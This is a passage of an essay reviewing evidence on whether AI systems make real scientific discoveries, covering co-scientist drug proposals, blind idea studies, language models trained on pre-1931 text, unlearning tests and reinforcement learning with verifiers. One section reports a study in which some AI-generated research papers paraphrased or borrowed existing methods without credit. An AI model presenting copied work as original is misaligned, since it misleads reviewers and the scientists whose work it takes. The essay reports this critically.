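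The system also had help from the material it was given. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received Costa's research question, introduction and list of references. A scientist who already knows the result writes an introduction that leads up to it and chooses references accordingly. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a large comparison of human and AI hypotheses, addressed the same problem. It found that the puzzle a paper sets out is sometimes just the hypothesis rephrased, as in "does A increase B?", so it excluded any background text that came too close to the answer.

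The result is still not trivial. The pieces of Swanson's discoveries were also already in print, and the co-scientist put its pieces together in two days. But this is only one recombination, and experts had chosen the question and gathered the relevant papers. The experiments confirming the hypothesis were already finished.

### Which of its proposals worked?

The co-scientist's proposals for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, are a better test because nobody knew the results beforehand. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked the system about epigenomic changes, which affect how cells use their genes without altering the DNA sequence. It suggested three drug targets. Gary Peltz, a Stanford University researcher on the team, chose two others after reading the literature. The team tested all five in organoids, tiny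 pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells.

Drugs aimed at two of the system's three targets reduced scarring without harming the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer. The only drug aimed at the third target didn't reduce scarring and was toxic. Neither of Peltz's choices worked. The published results are less favorable than Google's February 2025 announcement that all the treatments suggested by the system showed promising activity.

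Two out of three against none out of two is a comparison of only five targets. If two of the five work and both sides choose at random, both working targets will be among the system's three 3 times in 10. The targets weren't entirely new either. In 2015 Ding and colleagues reported that a drug aimed at one of them, a protein called BRD4, reduced liver fibrosis in mice. The system chose well from the available evidence, which is useful but only modestly novel.

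The system also proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Several of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory, at doses a patient could plausibly take. Many substances do that and then fail in people. The paper on the system came out in *Nature* in May 2026. It warns that the drugs still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

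The same issue of *Nature* described Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Robin suggested a drug that nobody had proposed for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. People tested its suggestions in experiments, and Robin interpreted the results and proposed what to try next. The drug needs clinical trials too.

Independent checks of AI discoveries are less common than announcements of them. *When AI Does Science* (2025) took three hypotheses about the effects of radiation on cells from another AI scientist, Kosmos, and compared each with results from randomly chosen genes. One hypothesis held up well, one was plausible but uncertain, and one was wrong. The comparison matters because a set of genes can seem to predict a patient's outcome when almost any other set would have predicted it about as well.

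### What happens when people carry out the ideas

Researchers have also judged machine-generated ideas in bulk, mostly in computer science, where trying one out takes weeks instead of years. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 specialists in language technology to write up one research idea each, and had a language model write ideas on the same topics. Seventy-nine specialists then scored the ideas without knowing their source. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 on a ten-point scale for novelty, and the human ideas averaged 4.84.

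That result got a lot of attention, but only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct. The human writers also said the ideas they submitted were fairly typical of their work, not their best.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each carry out one idea, chosen at random from the human and AI ideas. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about it. When new reviewers scored the finished projects, the scores of the AI ideas had fallen much further than those of the human ideas, for novelty as well as for effectiveness. The AI ideas had lost their lead, and on several measures the human ideas scored higher.

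The model behind those ideas dates from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. But the study also showed that experts overrated the AI ideas when they read only a one- or two-page plan, which suggests that plausible writing can make an idea seem better than it turns out to be when someone tries it.

Some of the apparently new work was plagiarized. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-generated research documents for plagiarism. The experts concluded that 24% either paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed substantially from one, without credit. Ordinary reviewers usually assume that an author hasn't copied others' work, so they don't check very closely.

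AI systems that do research now usually include an automatic novelty check, which searches for similar papers and decides which ideas are worth more computing time. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) argues that these checks are hard to trust, partly because human experts often disagree about whether a whole proposal is new, and partly because a check can reject a proposal based on the wrong earlier paper. The paper breaks each proposal into separate claims and looks for earlier work on each. The researchers put together 1,060 proposals to compare this approach with seven existing checks.

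*PreScience* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tests how well models can forecast research across a whole field, using about 100,000 AI papers from October 2023 to October 2025. In one test, a model was given a real paper's authors and the main works the paper built on, and had to write the title and abstract. Another model then scored how closely the result matched the real abstract, from 1 to 10. GPT-5, the best model tested, averaged about 5.6. Another test was to predict how much attention a paper would get, and highly cited papers were the hardest to forecast.

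A model that fails to guess what a particular team wrote might still write an equally good paper, so that failure isn't serious. The results of Ai2's simulation of a whole year of research are more worrying. Each month, a program chose teams and earlier papers for them to build on, a model wrote the new papers, and these joined the literature for the following month. Each simulated paper differed from earlier real work about as much as a real one would have, but the simulated papers grew more and more alike. The program had chosen more varied teams and sources than the real ones, so the lack of variety came from the model's writing.

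Generating more ideas can make up for a low success rate only if the ideas differ from one another, because a thousand versions of one idea offer little more chance of a breakthrough than one.

### Five billion pairs

Even if a generator never repeated itself, someone would still have to choose among its ideas. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that science consists of 100,000 concepts, which form about 5 billion pairs. If one pair in 10 million contains a valuable idea that nobody has noticed, those 5 billion pairs contain 500 such ideas.

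Suppose a model examines every pair and judges it correctly 99% of the time. It will keep 495 of the 500 good ideas, but also 1% of the bad ones, which is 50 million. Only about one idea in 100,000 on the list will be good. Checking the list properly at $100 an idea would cost $5 billion, and in biology $100 would hardly pay for a single experiment.

Running the list through more filters would help a great deal if the filters made different mistakes. A second filter of the same quality would leave 500,000 bad ideas, a third 5,000 and a fourth 50, while about 480 of the good ones would survive all four. But language models learn from much the same text, so a bad idea that gets past one will often get past the next.

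A scientist can instead start with a question. Picking one concept, such as Raynaud's syndrome, leaves only about 100,000 pairs to consider, and the filter will wrongly keep about 1,000 of them. Checking those would take about as much work as going down the early program's ranking for Raynaud's to fish oil, in 1,025th place. But 500 good pairs involve at most 1,000 of the 100,000 concepts, so at least 99% of concepts have no valuable partner. Much of the work of selection therefore lies in choosing the question, and in the gene-transfer test the Imperial scientists had chosen it before they typed anything.

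The numbers in this example are invented, and real pairs are not all alike. A good model can rule out most of them immediately, as a chemist can. But the example shows how accurate the filter has to be when good ideas are rare. For half the ideas on the final list to be good, the filter could keep only about one in 10 million bad ideas. Uzunoglu and colleagues expressed the same difficulty as a ratio of discoveries to falsehoods.

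Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that the system spends most of its computation on verifying hypotheses, mainly by checking them against papers and databases. These checks can remove ideas that existing evidence contradicts, but they can't settle ideas that existing evidence doesn't address, which include most new ones. The engineers also see a conflict between caution and originality, because a system adjusted to be cautious tends to drift towards what people already know, and one adjusted to be original is more likely to be wrong.

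### Gwern's daydreaming loop

Gwern's proposal, in *LLM Daydreaming*, is to accept the waste and search anyway. People seem to get ideas when they aren't working on anything in particular, and Gwern suggests, without claiming to know, that the brain spends its idle time pairing up memories and noticing when a pair is interesting. A language model normally does nothing between one request and the next. A program could make it do something similar:

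1. Pick two pieces of stored knowledge at random.
2. Ask a model to look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Ask a second model to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best results to the store, so that they can form part of later pairs.

For the loop to work, judging an idea must be easier than inventing one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. The last step also saves a lot of searching, because the program doesn't have to try groups of three concepts directly. If two of the three make an interesting pair, the program stores that pair as a single item and can later match it with the third.

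Gwern calls this background thinking a "daydreaming tax" and guesses that it could take as much as 20 times the computation of ordinary work. Few users would pay 20 times as much for an occasional insight. Restricting the search to related subjects would reduce the computation, but the best ideas may come from concepts that seem unrelated. Gwern therefore expects AI companies to run such searches themselves and use the results to train smaller, cheaper models. Competitors would find those ideas hard to copy by questioning the finished models, because they wouldn't know what to ask.

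In the hypothetical example, going through all 5 billion pairs at one cent each would cost $50 million, which a large AI company could afford. The bigger problem is the 50 million bad ideas that survive, with only another model to catch them. Gwern calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and asks whether the results need outside review before they are saved. A generator that runs for long enough will produce ideas with flaws the critic can't detect, and the program will then save those ideas and build on them.

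## Do models find what was missing from their training data?

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of whether AI can make a major scientific discovery. The test is to train a language model only on text written up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that Hassabis made the proposal at a summit in New Delhi and thinks it would test for general AI. In other remarks, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked whether a system could have come up with relativity using only the information Einstein had. He thought current systems were still pretty far from it.

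When a model's training data stops at a cutoff date, the experimenter knows what the data lacked. Nobody could say exactly how much Google's co-scientist had added to published work with its answer about gene transfer. There should be no such doubt with a model that has a 1911 cutoff, and the right answer is in modern physics textbooks.

The cutoff year matters a lot, though. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, and in 1911 he used that equivalence to predict that gravity bends light. The training data for a model with a 1911 cutoff could include all of this, if it covered German journals. Passing Hassabis's test would therefore not refute Zahavy, who allows that a model might derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. Testing Zahavy's claim would require training text that stops before 1907.

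Failure would be hard to interpret too, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed the same test.

### GPT-1900

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, chose an earlier cutoff date. Hla's GPT-1900 has about 3.3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Hla trained it on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900 to see whether it would produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity.

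After this pretraining, Hla trained the model on physics texts, then on example answers about physics, and finally with reinforcement learning. In the last stage, Hla gave it observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as radioactive decay and the glow of hot objects, and rewarded it for explaining why the old physics failed.

*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the page for one of the resulting versions, lists a physics score of 0.58 and names a later version, v11, as the best. It doesn't explain the scale or the grading method. The score may be useful for comparing Hla's versions with each other, but it can't show how close any of them came to modern physics.

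In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal, but only if its frequency is high enough, however bright it is. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy. When told about the effect, GPT-1900 once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea, as 张 points out, but such answers were rare and led to nothing further. The model usually failed, more often imitating its sources' phrasing than correctly relating the phenomena.

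Even the good answer is less impressive than it looks. Some version of the idea was probably in the training data, because Newton had argued that light consists of particles and nineteenth-century books described his theory as the defeated rival of the wave theory. Hla also chose the puzzles with hindsight, whereas physicists in 1900 had plenty of unexplained observations and didn't know which would overturn physics. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about the lift, which is the step that Zahavy thinks a language model can't take.

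Rewards can also give a model hindsight. If a grader who knows modern physics gives higher marks to answers that resemble it, the model will learn some modern physics over thousands of graded attempts, even if it never reads any.

Hla also released a model of the same size, described in *GPT-1905* (under the username mhla). Its training data, about 40 billion tokens, cover Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, so it starts closer to special relativity.

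### Two larger models of the past

A bigger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe it as the largest model of its kind that they knew of. They suggest testing such models on later inventions, like the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. These tests are still plans, and what they have measured so far is more modest.

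In one test, researchers gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and calculated how improbable the wording was according to the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s. This is a reasonable check that the 1930 cutoff on the training data worked, but it doesn't show whether talkie could discover a law of nature.

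Their other test is closer to discovery. Nobody in 1930 had written a program for a digital computer, so they showed models trained on old text a few examples of Python code and asked them to write new programs. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem. In one problem, the models were given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. talkie solved this by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

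Levine and colleagues take this correct one-character change as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. All the correct answers were either single-line programs or small changes to the examples. Larger models did slowly but steadily better, though still far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, which contains a lot of code.

TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, just before the First World War. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built it from 54 billion tokens of historical English. They concentrated on keeping later text out and didn't test whether the model could discover anything. But they did compare several models of the past on the same questions:

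| Model | Cutoff | Hard school science questions | Earlier events recalled | Later events recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 23.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 27.9% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 35.6% | 34.5% | 0.9% |

The science scores are for the models straight after pretraining, and the other columns are for versions later trained to answer questions. A model was counted as recalling an earlier event if it gave the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. For later events, it didn't have to give the year.

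Most of the science questions offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-1900 did no better than that before its physics training, and TypewriterLM did only slightly better. A modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 51.6%. Some of the difference comes from the questions' modern wording, but a model that barely beats guessing on school science was unlikely to discover quantum mechanics.

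These models are weak partly because old text is scarce and of poor quality. Computers had to transcribe it from scanned pages, and their mistakes make it harder for models to learn from. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised that to 70%.

The old text also contains little science. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training data, and nearly all the rest is books from Harvard's library. Einstein and Planck published mainly in German, a language neither TypewriterLM nor talkie could usefully read.

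### Text that arrives from the future

A model of the past is useful for these tests only if its training data contains nothing from after the cutoff, which is hard to ensure. For example, talkie can output some facts from after its cutoff. It can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his laws. It can also give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

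Later text can get into the training data through a wrong date in a library catalogue, or through a modern introduction or footnote in an old book. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals. The catalogue dated each volume by the year its series began, so later volumes passed the date filter.

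Modern AI models can also introduce modern material into a model trained on old text. Levine and colleagues found that the best transcription programs tend to insert modern facts into their transcriptions of old pages. They also used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version of talkie spoke in listicles. GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern models wrote freely. Luo and colleagues avoided this by limiting every answer in TypewriterLM's instruction training to words from a passage published before the cutoff, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

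The small leakage rates in the table are probably too low. Even by the looser standard, TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of only about 20% of the earlier events, although its training data must have covered many more. It would presumably miss most of the later events in its data too, so a low rate for a model with such poor recall doesn't show that its data has few leaks.

Even a small leak could spoil the test, and one popular book on relativity would be enough. If one token in every ten thousand of TypewriterLM's data had the wrong date, that would be 5.4 million tokens, or about 40 ordinary books.

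If a small model fails to find relativity, it is most likely because the model is bad at physics in general. If a leaky model succeeds, it may have read the answer. Researchers can partly rule out general weakness at physics by checking whether the model can solve problems of similar difficulty from before its cutoff. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on text from the web. If the twin can't explain relativity even after reading about it, we can learn almost nothing from the older model's failure.

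To confirm that a model had found something missing from its training data, someone would have to search that data for the answer, including partial and garbled versions. This is possible for models whose makers keep the data, and it would be far more convincing than a low average rate of leakage.

### Hiding the names

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so some researchers instead test an existing model on a disguised version of the discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind with a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The model had to identify which of two rival explanations was the reinterpretation, meaning the one that changed the concepts and not just the details.

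Three of the five episodes came from the history of physics. In one, Lorentz and Einstein had theories with the same equations, but Lorentz kept the aether, an undetectable substance that was supposed to carry light, and Einstein dropped it. In another, Dan Shechtman's team reported a metal with a kind of order that crystals weren't supposed to have, and Linus Pauling replied that it was several ordinary crystals grown together. The researchers invented the other two episodes as controls.

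In some trials the model saw the usual names, and in others arbitrary labels replaced them. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Episode | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust dimming distant supernovae | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| New kind of crystal or several ordinary ones | 100% | 50% |
| The two made-up episodes | 83% | 25% |
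| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

With the names hidden, the model did no better than chance overall. Relativity was the exception, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognizable whatever the symbols are called. Leaving out the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data made little difference, with the model getting 53% right. The researchers conclude that on these episodes the model behaves as though it is recalling the answer rather than judging the explanations.

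That may be right for the crystals, but it doesn't fit the made-up episodes very well. They had no history for the model to recall, yet its accuracy on them fell the most, from 83% to 25%. Perhaps meaningful names make a problem easier to follow. People would also find a physics problem harder if every "mass" and "velocity" became an arbitrary label. The researchers mention that renaming things lowers models' scores even in school arithmetic.

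A score of 25% on a two-way choice is also odd, because guessing should get about half right. The model may have been using some misleading feature of the descriptions. The overall 48% combines a perfect score on relativity with 35% accuracy on the other four episodes.

Five episodes are a very small sample, and asking the same question twelve times doesn't make it larger. The researchers don't claim that the result holds beyond these episodes. Recognising the better of two finished ideas is also much easier than coming up with one. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, sets a harder task. It turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without their technical terms and asks models to reconstruct the solutions.

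### Making a model forget

Another possibility is to take a strong modern model and delete a discovery from it. Researchers already have methods for "unlearning", which they developed to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous information. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes using them to test for discovery. In an ablation, a researcher removes one part of a system to find out what the rest can do without it. The test would go as follows:

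1. Choose a result, such as a theorem.
2. List everything that would give it away, including paraphrases, the intermediate results that lead to it and indirect routes. Yang calls this the "forget-closure".
3. Make the model unlearn all of it, and check that no trace is left.
4. Give the model only basic axioms and tools, and see whether it can derive the result again.

Yang's paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. It suggests starting with a theorem of medium difficulty or with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a long text. A proof checker or a set of hidden tests would mark the model's answer.

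A test based on unlearning could use a model far stronger than talkie. But unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it, and a little further training or a clever prompt can bring it back. A model that seems to rediscover a theorem might therefore only be remembering it. Yang expects the test to become stricter as unlearning improves.

The second step seems harder to me. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a complete list of what leads to it would include the axioms, which the model is supposed to keep. Someone therefore has to decide where the list should stop. A list that is too short will leave hints behind, because later mathematicians chose their definitions and notation with the theorem in mind, while one that is too long may remove skills the model needs for any proof. Yang would check for such damage by testing the model on unrelated questions, but those might not reveal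 damage confined to the relevant area.

### Nothing from something

Controlling what a model knows is much easier when the missing idea is very simple. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether small language models could work out the number zero.

The models trained on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, with two to four single digits on the left. No sum in the training set had a zero on the left or an answer of exactly zero. The models saw the symbol 0 only as the last digit of numbers such as 10 and 20. The test used sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

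The main model was the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Some copies were first trained on English text from the web. To remove digits and mathematical symbols from this text, the researchers turned most numbers into words and discarded any document that still contained other symbols, which left about 45% of the collection. These copies had therefore been trained on English but not on written arithmetic.

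None of the models learned to handle zero, with or without English. They became good at sums like those in the training set, but made no progress on the test sums however long they trained. Two larger models, of a billion parameters each, also failed. Their earlier training had included plenty of arithmetic, so the researchers gave them new symbols for the digits.

The models learned quickly once they had some examples. When Zeng and colleagues put 64 sums with zeros into the training set, the model trained on English prose got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. It needed about half as many examples as a model without English. Ordinary prose with no arithmetic in it made a new mathematical idea easier to learn from examples, but it did not help the model invent the idea.

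Part of the models' difficulty with zero seems to come from its place at the edge of the range of digits, where a missing digit has fewer neighbours to resemble. It isn't clear that zero was hard because it is a deep idea. When the researchers repeated the experiment with each of the other digits missing in turn, the models did best with digits in the middle of the range and worst with 0 and 9. In base 8, where the digits stop at 7, they did worst with 0 and 7. The researchers suggest that the models were interpolating between the digits they knew.

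People also took a long time to recognize zero as a number. The Babylonians used a mark to distinguish 3,601 from 61 but didn't think of it as a number, much as the models had seen 0 only as part of 10 or 20. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta defined zero as a number in 628, more than two thousand years later. The models also had to answer immediately, without reasoning step by step. Someone who knew that 9 + 1 = 10 and 9 + 2 = 11 might eventually work out that 0 comes just before 1, but probably not right away.

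### Orbits without gravity

A model can also have everything it needs in its data and still miss the idea. In 2025 Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues tested this on Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force between two bodies as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

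Researchers generated many planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were very accurate. They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. The model had in effect learned different laws of gravity for different planetary systems rather than Newton's law, and each was wrong in its own way, as 张 also reports.

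The model could predict orbits so well without Newton's law because they are smooth and regular. A planet's last few positions show the shape of its path and its speed, which is nearly enough to continue the curve. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately in the early seventeenth century without knowing about gravity. Newton's law was a breakthrough because it also applied to falling apples, the tides and comets, but that wider reach doesn't help a model that only has to predict orbits.

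This is direct evidence for one of the replies to Yudkowsky, that an objective which would reward an ability may not produce it. The training rewarded accurate prediction, and the model learned to predict accurately without using a general law. It is weaker evidence about language models, because this model was trained only on the positions of planets, not on physics texts, and was not instructed to prefer simple explanations. Programs that search directly for short formulas can recover such laws from the right measurements. Mullainathan wants researchers to judge AI theories by how simple they are and how much they explain, as well as how well they predict.

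### Papers from after the cutoff

The simplest way to find something missing from a model's training data is to wait for scientists to publish something new. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into a game. An AI agent is given a paper's topic and has to propose a question to investigate, then a study to answer it. The program reveals the result of the real study, and the agent decides whether to repeat the study, move on to another question or draw its conclusions. If a proposal doesn't match the paper, the agent gets a hint, and the fourth hint reveals the answer.

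Cui tested five leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None explored more than about 35% of the questions in the papers on average. All except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their training cutoff than on earlier ones. Cui concludes that part of the models' apparent skill is memory, and that they are better at interpolating between things they know than at dealing with new science.

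The first conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for the second is thin. Cui lists Claude's cutoff as September 2025 in a table from December of that year, so very few of the 30 papers can have been new to it. Companies also don't disclose exactly what their models were trained on. The newer papers may have been harder, or may have relied on other recent work that the models hadn't seen. A human neuroscientist who had been away for a year would have the same trouble. Cui accepts that we don't yet know whether the drop comes from a basic limit or from missing facts.

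The scoring also favours conformity, because the program accepts the agent's proposal only if its text is similar enough to the paper's own questions. An agent with a better idea than the original scientists had would get a hint to try something else.

Cui also sometimes gave the agents false results that contradicted the paper, to see whether they would ask to repeat the study. When shown the false results on their own, many models noticed a problem only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. They could do even worse in the middle of an investigation. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to automate discovery, because an agent that accepts whatever it is told will also miss real surprises.

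By contrast, models predicted results better than human experts did on BrainBench, an earlier test that Cui cites and that also used recent neuroscience papers. Both findings could be true, because picking the right result is easier than deciding what to study.

### Stronger models

All these results come from models that are small, old by the standards of late 2026, or both. They are fairly good evidence that a model with up to a few billion parameters rarely gets beyond small changes to what it has seen unless someone gives it examples of the new idea. They also show that some apparent successes are recall of training data. They can't show what a much stronger model would do, and talkie's slow improvement at programming is a reason not to assume a stronger model would fail in the same way.

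It may not be possible to build a strong model with a 1911 cutoff just by collecting more text. Levine and colleagues planned to follow talkie in the summer of 2026 with a model on the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They estimate that they could eventually gather well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That model would be much better than talkie but still far behind the models that now prove famous conjectures. The supply of old text is fixed, and a 1911 cutoff would leave less of it.

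Open problems have no known solutions that could have leaked into the training data, so the strongest models can be tested on them with everything they know. Models tested this way have clearly found things that were missing, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Humphries (2026) reports in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* that OpenAI's newest model can also research open questions in history from start to finish, forming hypotheses as it goes.

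Mullainathan, whose own study found no law of gravity in a model that predicted orbits, doesn't think the limit applies to every model. In May 2026, an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made about 80 years earlier. 张 reports that Mullainathan considered this a real conceptual advance, because the AI had introduced some new abstractions on a small scale instead of trying every possibility. But Mullainathan added that it had still drawn together ideas from the existing literature and had not produced anything like Einstein's leap.

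Unlike Hassabis's test, open problems have the drawback that someone has already stated the question. The models that solve them have also trained with verifiers, so their success doesn't show what models can learn from text alone.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by taking a model trained only on text from 1911 or earlier and letting it practise on mathematics of the period with a proof checker. The checker's feedback would contain no information about gravity, so if the model then found general relativity, it would have done so without being told the physics.

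## What does training by trial and checking add to training on text?

A proof checker shows only whether a proof is correct. Yet much of language models' recent skill at mathematics and programming comes from training on feedback this limited.

### Attempts, check, update

Reinforcement learning with a verifier comes in several versions. In one common version, a round of training goes like this:

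1. A program gives the model a problem, and the model writes eight solutions. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. The verifier marks each solution 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each mark with the average of the eight. If two solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives scores of +1.73 and −0.58.
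4. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that every word of the two right solutions becomes slightly more probable and every word of the six wrong ones slightly less, in proportion to those scores.

Nobody gives the model a good solution. The program can't identify which steps of a solution were right, so when a solution succeeds despite a mistake, the mistake becomes more probable along with every other step. Over many rounds this problem tends to correct itself, because mistakes appear more often in solutions that fail.

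If all eight solutions fail, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems just beyond a model's ability therefore teach it the least. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has less than an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight.

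Training by trial and checking adds information about which of the model's own attempts work. Each right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, far less than a page of a textbook, but it is information that no textbook contains. For example, a model can train on every published warning about division by zero without learning that it tends to make this mistake itself.

What a model can discover through trial and checking depends on where its score comes from. In most mathematical training, the verifier compares the model's final answer with a stored one, so the model can discover only a route to an answer somebody already knew. A proof checker needs only the statement to be proved, which may be an open problem. A score that comes from timing a program on a real machine, or from an experiment, can give the model information about the world that nobody has written down.

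### Sharing knowledge and creating it

The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026), distinguishes knowledge-sharing models from knowledge-creating ones. Knowledge-sharing models learn from human judgment, such as ratings by paid experts, and can answer questions up to the limits of human expertise but rarely beyond. Knowledge-creating models learn by checking their answers against the world, or against another source of truth that doesn't depend on opinion, and can go past those limits.

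Additional computation should help a knowledge-creating model more than a knowledge-sharing one. A knowledge-sharing model can give roughly an expert's answer the first time it is asked, and asking again adds little. With a knowledge-creating model, it can be worth generating billions of tokens on one problem if many people can use the solution.

Cunningham (2025), in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, had already modelled the first kind mathematically. The paper treats a question as a list of features and its answer as a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. A language model that has seen some questions answered can estimate the answer to a new one, with an expected squared error proportional to the squared distance between the new question and the space that the old ones span. The error is zero for any question inside that space, even one nobody has asked, but reading more questions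 of the same kind doesn't help with those outside it. This is close to Ord's point about hyperpolation.

Cunningham calls the distinction a continuum, and it has to be one because some models don't fit neatly on either side. A model that practises on exam questions with an answer key has its answers checked against the truth, but people already knew every answer it gets right during training. The chess models that outplayed the players they learned from did so by imitation alone.

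David Silver and Richard Sutton make a more sweeping argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver led the work on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They write that breakthroughs lie beyond current human understanding and "cannot be captured by existing human data". They propose that systems learn from experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting and seeing what happens. Their mathematical example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

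They also want rewards to come from the consequences of a system's actions. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it is guessing how good the cake will be, while someone who eats the cake knows. If experts do the scoring, a system can't learn any strategy that the experts undervalue. They argue that a system without contact with the world becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. If it were trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago, it might explain a physical problem in theistic terms, and if it were trained on the thought of 300 years ago, it might use Newton's terms.

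The point about rewards is strong, but the claim about human data is overstated. Swanson's discoveries came from published papers, and Einstein's work on gravity began largely from a conflict between existing theories rather than a new observation.

### Does practice create abilities or sharpen them?

A model that solves more problems after practice may have learned something new or only become more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k measures reliability when k = 1 and comes closer to measuring how many problems the model can solve at all when k = 256.

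"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

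Practice can make a model better on average while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. With a hundred attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training then raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, its average score on one attempt rises from 10% to 45%, but it can no longer solve the second problem, however many attempts it gets.

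Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model's correct answers were lucky guesses. Of 25 school problems that the model rarely solved, it solved 24 at least once by sound reasoning. They conclude that the base models were already capable of the reasoning that the trained models use.

Another result from the same paper counts against the idea that practice supplies what text cannot. In this comparison, training a base model on solutions written by a stronger model expanded the range of problems it could solve, whereas practice did not. Those solutions are text, and they are process traces of the stronger model's working.

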